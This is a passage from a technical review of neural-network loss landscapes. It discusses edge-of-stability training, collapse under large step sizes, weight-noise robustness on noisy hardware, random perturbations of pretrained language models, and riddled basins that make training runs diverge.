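This is less than a² only if ηλ < 2/(1 + σ²/(Ma²)), a simpler form of the condition they prove. With a = σ, the limit is 1 for one perturbation per step and 1.6 for four, instead of 2. The limit falls towards zero near the minimum, so the loss stops falling on average there, and the weights jitter around the minimum without diverging as long as ηλ < 2.

The theory held reasonably well for real networks. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalue stayed near the lower limit instead of 2/η. More noise and fewer perturbations per step gave flatter solutions, although some of the noisiest runs diverged. A ResNet-20 and a vision transformer also reached flatter solutions than with ordinary gradient descent, and all three networks had higher test accuracy.

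Ghosh and colleagues start from an objective equal to the average loss minus the entropy of a distribution over weights. In their experiments with a fixed-width distribution, the entropy was constant, so it can't explain the results. They also tested IVON, an optimiser that learns the width. Lowering IVON's temperature narrowed the distribution and led to sharper solutions. This links temperature to stability during training, but they did not use entropy to predict which runs would diverge.

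#### Too flat too soon

If large steps lead to flat regions, one could try taking the largest steps that still converge. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Flatland* with a method that doubles or halves the step size at each iteration until it finds the largest one that keeps the loss below a reference value based on earlier losses. They trained several kinds of image classifier on 5,000 images each, using all 5,000 at every step. The product of step size and largest eigenvalue was often above 2 from the start of training.

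In many runs the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. Galli and colleagues proved that it cannot fall below 2/K when the loss is the squared error averaged over the K outputs and the last layer has biases. Changing the bias of one output by b changes that output by b on every example, so the curvature along each of the K biases is always 2/K. These curvatures are diagonal entries of the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as every diagonal entry.

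Networks whose loss entropy fell to its lowest value, 2/K, within about 100 iterations stopped learning, and their accuracy stayed at chance. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the units output almost exactly zero, and the hidden layers' gradients dropped to around 0.0001. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so these networks were at saddle points of the loss, not minima. Other runs approached 2/K later, for example after 1,200 iterations, but did not quite reach it, and they often ended with low training loss and high test accuracy.

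The remedy was to keep the step size η below K. At the edge of stability the largest eigenvalue is about 2/η, so a step size of K forces it down to about 2/K, while a smaller step size allows slightly sharper valleys. With this cap, runs that had been stuck began to learn. Galli and colleagues caution that larger experiments are needed to confirm the gains in test accuracy.

The stuck networks would have had an almost perfect loss entropy. At least K eigenvalues of any such network are 2/K or more, so if none is negative, −log Z under the quadratic formula is at least (K/2) log(1 + 2σ²/(KT)). For ten classes and σ²/T = 1, this minimum is 0.91. A stuck network has K eigenvalues of exactly 2/K, and the rest come in pairs that add up to zero, which raises its loss entropy slightly. The problem is immediately visible in the training loss, which stays at 0.09, the value for random guessing among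 ten classes. Anyone who monitors loss entropy during training therefore has to monitor the loss as well.

There may be no single number that can predict a training collapse. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, deliberately disturbed training runs in reinforcement learning and language modelling. In one test, a simulated running robot trained with the PPO algorithm never recovered from a single jump in the step size, while two other algorithms that had performed similarly before the jump kept learning. No single indicator reliably showed how close a run was to collapse. Several signals drifted together before a collapse, but the analysis established this only in retrospect.

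None of the studies cited here tested whether an entropy over weight perturbations predicts that training will diverge. The step-size condition gives little reason to expect the entropy to predict divergence better than the largest eigenvalue or critical sharpness.

### Robustness of a finished network

Loss entropy is best suited to predicting a network's stability on noisy hardware, because such hardware perturbs the weights randomly. If a chip adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, the loss increases measured by the simple sampling procedure are those that would occur across a batch of such chips.

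The perturbations should closely match the expected changes to the weights. If the expected noise grows with the size of the weights, the perturbations should too. Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between plus and minus half the gap between neighbouring levels, so their standard deviation σ is the gap divided by √12. For a layer with weights between −r and r and 16 evenly spaced levels (4 bits), the gap is 0.133r and σ is about 0.038r. Rounding always gives the same result for the same weights, so if the rounding scheme is known, it is simpler to round the network and measure its loss once. Random perturbations are more useful while the scheme is undecided.

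Even with the right perturbations, the reweighting by exp(−ΔL/T) needs a justification, because it favours the copies with the smallest loss increases and the noise on a real chip does not. In the earlier examples, with loss increases of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), local entropy is higher for the uneven set. This suits a manufacturer who can test every chip and discard the bad half. The entropy of the sampled shares is higher for the even set, which suits a manufacturer who has to ship every chip and wants them all to behave alike. The plain average is enough to measure the expected loss increase, and it is 0.1 for both sets.

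Local entropy also puts an upper limit on the share of chips that can be acceptable. Every copy whose loss rises by no more than T adds a term of at least 1/e to the average that defines Z, so the share of such copies is at most eZ. If T is the largest tolerable loss increase and log Z is −5, fewer than 2% of chips will be acceptable.

#### Matching the noise during training

It seems natural to train a network with the noise it will have in use. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* tests this by training ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100 with random weight noise proportional to the largest weight in each group. The table gives test accuracy under noise, in per cent, and includes SAM, which trains against the worst nearby weight perturbation.

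| Noise in use | Ordinary training | Trained with the same noise | Best result with stronger noise | Best result with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.64 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 75.82 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 59.39 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

For every noise level in use, the best of the networks trained with noise had been trained with stronger noise than that level. The gain over training with equal noise was negligible at the lowest level, and much stronger training noise did worse than equal noise at the two lowest levels. The paper explains the advantage of stronger noise with a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss under noise. Stronger training noise raises the training loss under noise but shrinks the term that depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise, and the decrease can be larger than the increase.

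On a set of small ImageNet images, the network trained with a noise level of 0.08 had the worst accuracy on noisy training data at every noise level tested, but the best accuracy on noisy test data. Loss entropy is defined using the training loss, so with σ matched to the hardware it would measure damage to performance on the training set and could rank the networks in the wrong order. Computing the loss increases on held-out data is better for this purpose.

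The size of the noise can also reverse the ranking of training methods. The paper simulates two kinds of analogue memory, one with about ten times the total weight error of the other. With the smaller errors, SAM reached 80.28%, ordinary training 79.31% and noise training 78.95%. With the larger errors, noise training reached 73.96%, SAM 68.42% and ordinary training 65.61%. A robustness score measured at one σ therefore can't be carried over to hardware with a different error rate.

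Large perturbations also caused a problem similar to the one in Flatland. Strong SAM perturbations early in training drove the weights into flat regions with tiny gradients, where learning stalled. Increasing the perturbations gradually helped. At a noise level of 0.07, it raised accuracy from 61.36% to 65.27% for noise training and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM.

#### Perturbations that improve a model

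Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many random perturbations of a large pretrained language model improve its performance on particular tasks. They define solution density as the probability that adding Gaussian noise to the weights raises the model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin. They measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using a noise level of 0.001. For each margin, the density rose steadily with model size. On some tasks, most perturbations increased accuracy.

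With a margin of zero, solution density is the share of nearby models that do at least as well as the original. Its logarithm is therefore a pass-or-fail form of local entropy, like the one Pittorino and colleagues used, but with a task score instead of the training error. If more than half of the perturbations pass, this entropy lies between −0.69 and its maximum of 0. Of these studies, Neural Thickets comes closest to measuring entropy in large models, but Gan and Isola did not use solution density to predict how well a model would withstand damage.

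Of 500 perturbations tested on seven tasks, those that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola conclude that a flat pre-training loss can hide uneven losses on individual tasks. Suppose the pre-training loss is the average of two task losses, and a perturbation raises one by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The average doesn't change, so the perturbation would look harmless in a loss entropy computed from the average, even though the model had got worse at one task. A robustness test should therefore use the loss on the task that matters.

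Gan and Isola also turned the finding into a training method. They generate up to 5,000 perturbed models, keep the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and choose each answer by a vote among them. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights to 86.7%. About 19 points of that came from answers the original model had got right but formatted incorrectly, and about 12 from problems it had got wrong.

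Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. On an arithmetic puzzle, the original model scored 66.6%, and a vote among models with all their weights perturbed scored 90.8%. Perturbing a single component of the model's first block recovered at least 85% of that gain. They then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the model's output scores for each word. With the same selection and voting, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of perturbing all the weights in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, better in three and worse in three.

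The voting gains are therefore poor evidence that the weights around a pretrained model contain special experts. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure there, and their results don't contradict the measured densities. They show that small weight changes affect the model mainly by shifting its outputs, which suggests that a flat region of weight space is one where the outputs barely move.

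### Divergence between runs

Two training runs that start almost identically can still produce different networks. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) fixed every source of randomness and changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly multiplied one weight by 1.001. The finished networks disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different random seeds.

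Ly and Gong (2025) propose an explanation in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026). The basin of a solution is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the boundary between two basins is smooth, a small change to starting weights well inside one basin doesn't change which solution training reaches. Ly and Gong argue that the basins of neural networks are often riddled, which means that every start leading to one solution has starts leading to another arbitrarily close to it.

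#### How a basin becomes riddled

The preprint shows this in a network with two hidden units and four weights, trained on eight data points. Units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so a run that starts on the plane where the two units are identical never leaves it. At a step size of 2.7, training on the plane is chaotic. If a run starts slightly off the plane, its distance from the plane shrinks by about 2% per step on average, but this rate fluctuates. The run moved away from the plane in 29% of 32-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. Some runs therefore escape to another solution instead of converging to the plane, and they start arbitrarily close to runs that don't escape.

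Ly and Gong measure the effect by the probability f that two starting points a distance ε apart lead to different solutions. For small ε, f is proportional to ε^φ. With a smooth boundary, φ is 1, so halving the distance halves the probability. In the small network, φ was 0.08, so halving the probability requires a distance about 6,000 times smaller.

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks of several types, including image classifiers and the language model BERT. Their main example is an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, half of them with random labels. On a grid of starting weights, runs ended in 1,772 different places, which they told apart by the set of units that had died out. The exponent φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε. Ordinary processors, where the calculation is exactly repeatable, gave the same result, so hardware noise can't be the cause.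 The functions the networks learned showed the same insensitivity to ε. For the large networks, this evidence is consistent with riddled basins but does not prove their existence.

#### Did any measure of the landscape predict it?

Ly and Gong diagnose irreproducibility by training many pairs of networks, not by examining the loss landscape around a single network. Kwok and colleagues compare trained pairs by the distance between their weights, the loss barrier between the two networks, that barrier after reordering the units to match, and the similarity of their internal activations. All of these methods require training both networks first.

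*A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) comes closest to explaining divergence between runs in terms of curvature. It connects sensitivity to rounding errors with the step-size limit. In an initial check, three runs with fixed seeds and no added error matched exactly, each ending at 93.47% accuracy, so only floating-point error could explain later differences. The paper ties divergence to a stability condition, but does not yet forecast it for a particular network.

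There is reason to expect loss entropy to predict stability poorly, because negative curvature raises it but also drives training runs apart. If two runs differ by a small vector δ and use the same batches, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the difference to (I − ηH)δ. The difference grows along eigenvectors of the Hessian H whose eigenvalue λ is negative or greater than 2/η. The most negative eigenvalue in Chaudhari and colleagues' digit classifier is −0.46, so the difference grows by 4.6% per step in that direction at a step size of 0.1. A one-bit difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would then reach 0.01 in about 370 steps. In the quadratic formula, the same eigenvalue raises loss entropy by 0.31 at σ²/T = 1, which makes the landscape look flatter.

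Loss entropy is also measured at the wrong time to predict stability. It describes the region around the finished weights, while Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances matter mostly in the first steps of training. One could compute it at early checkpoints instead and compare it with how far pairs of runs later diverge. None of the studies cited here did this with loss entropy or any other measure of the landscape around a single network.
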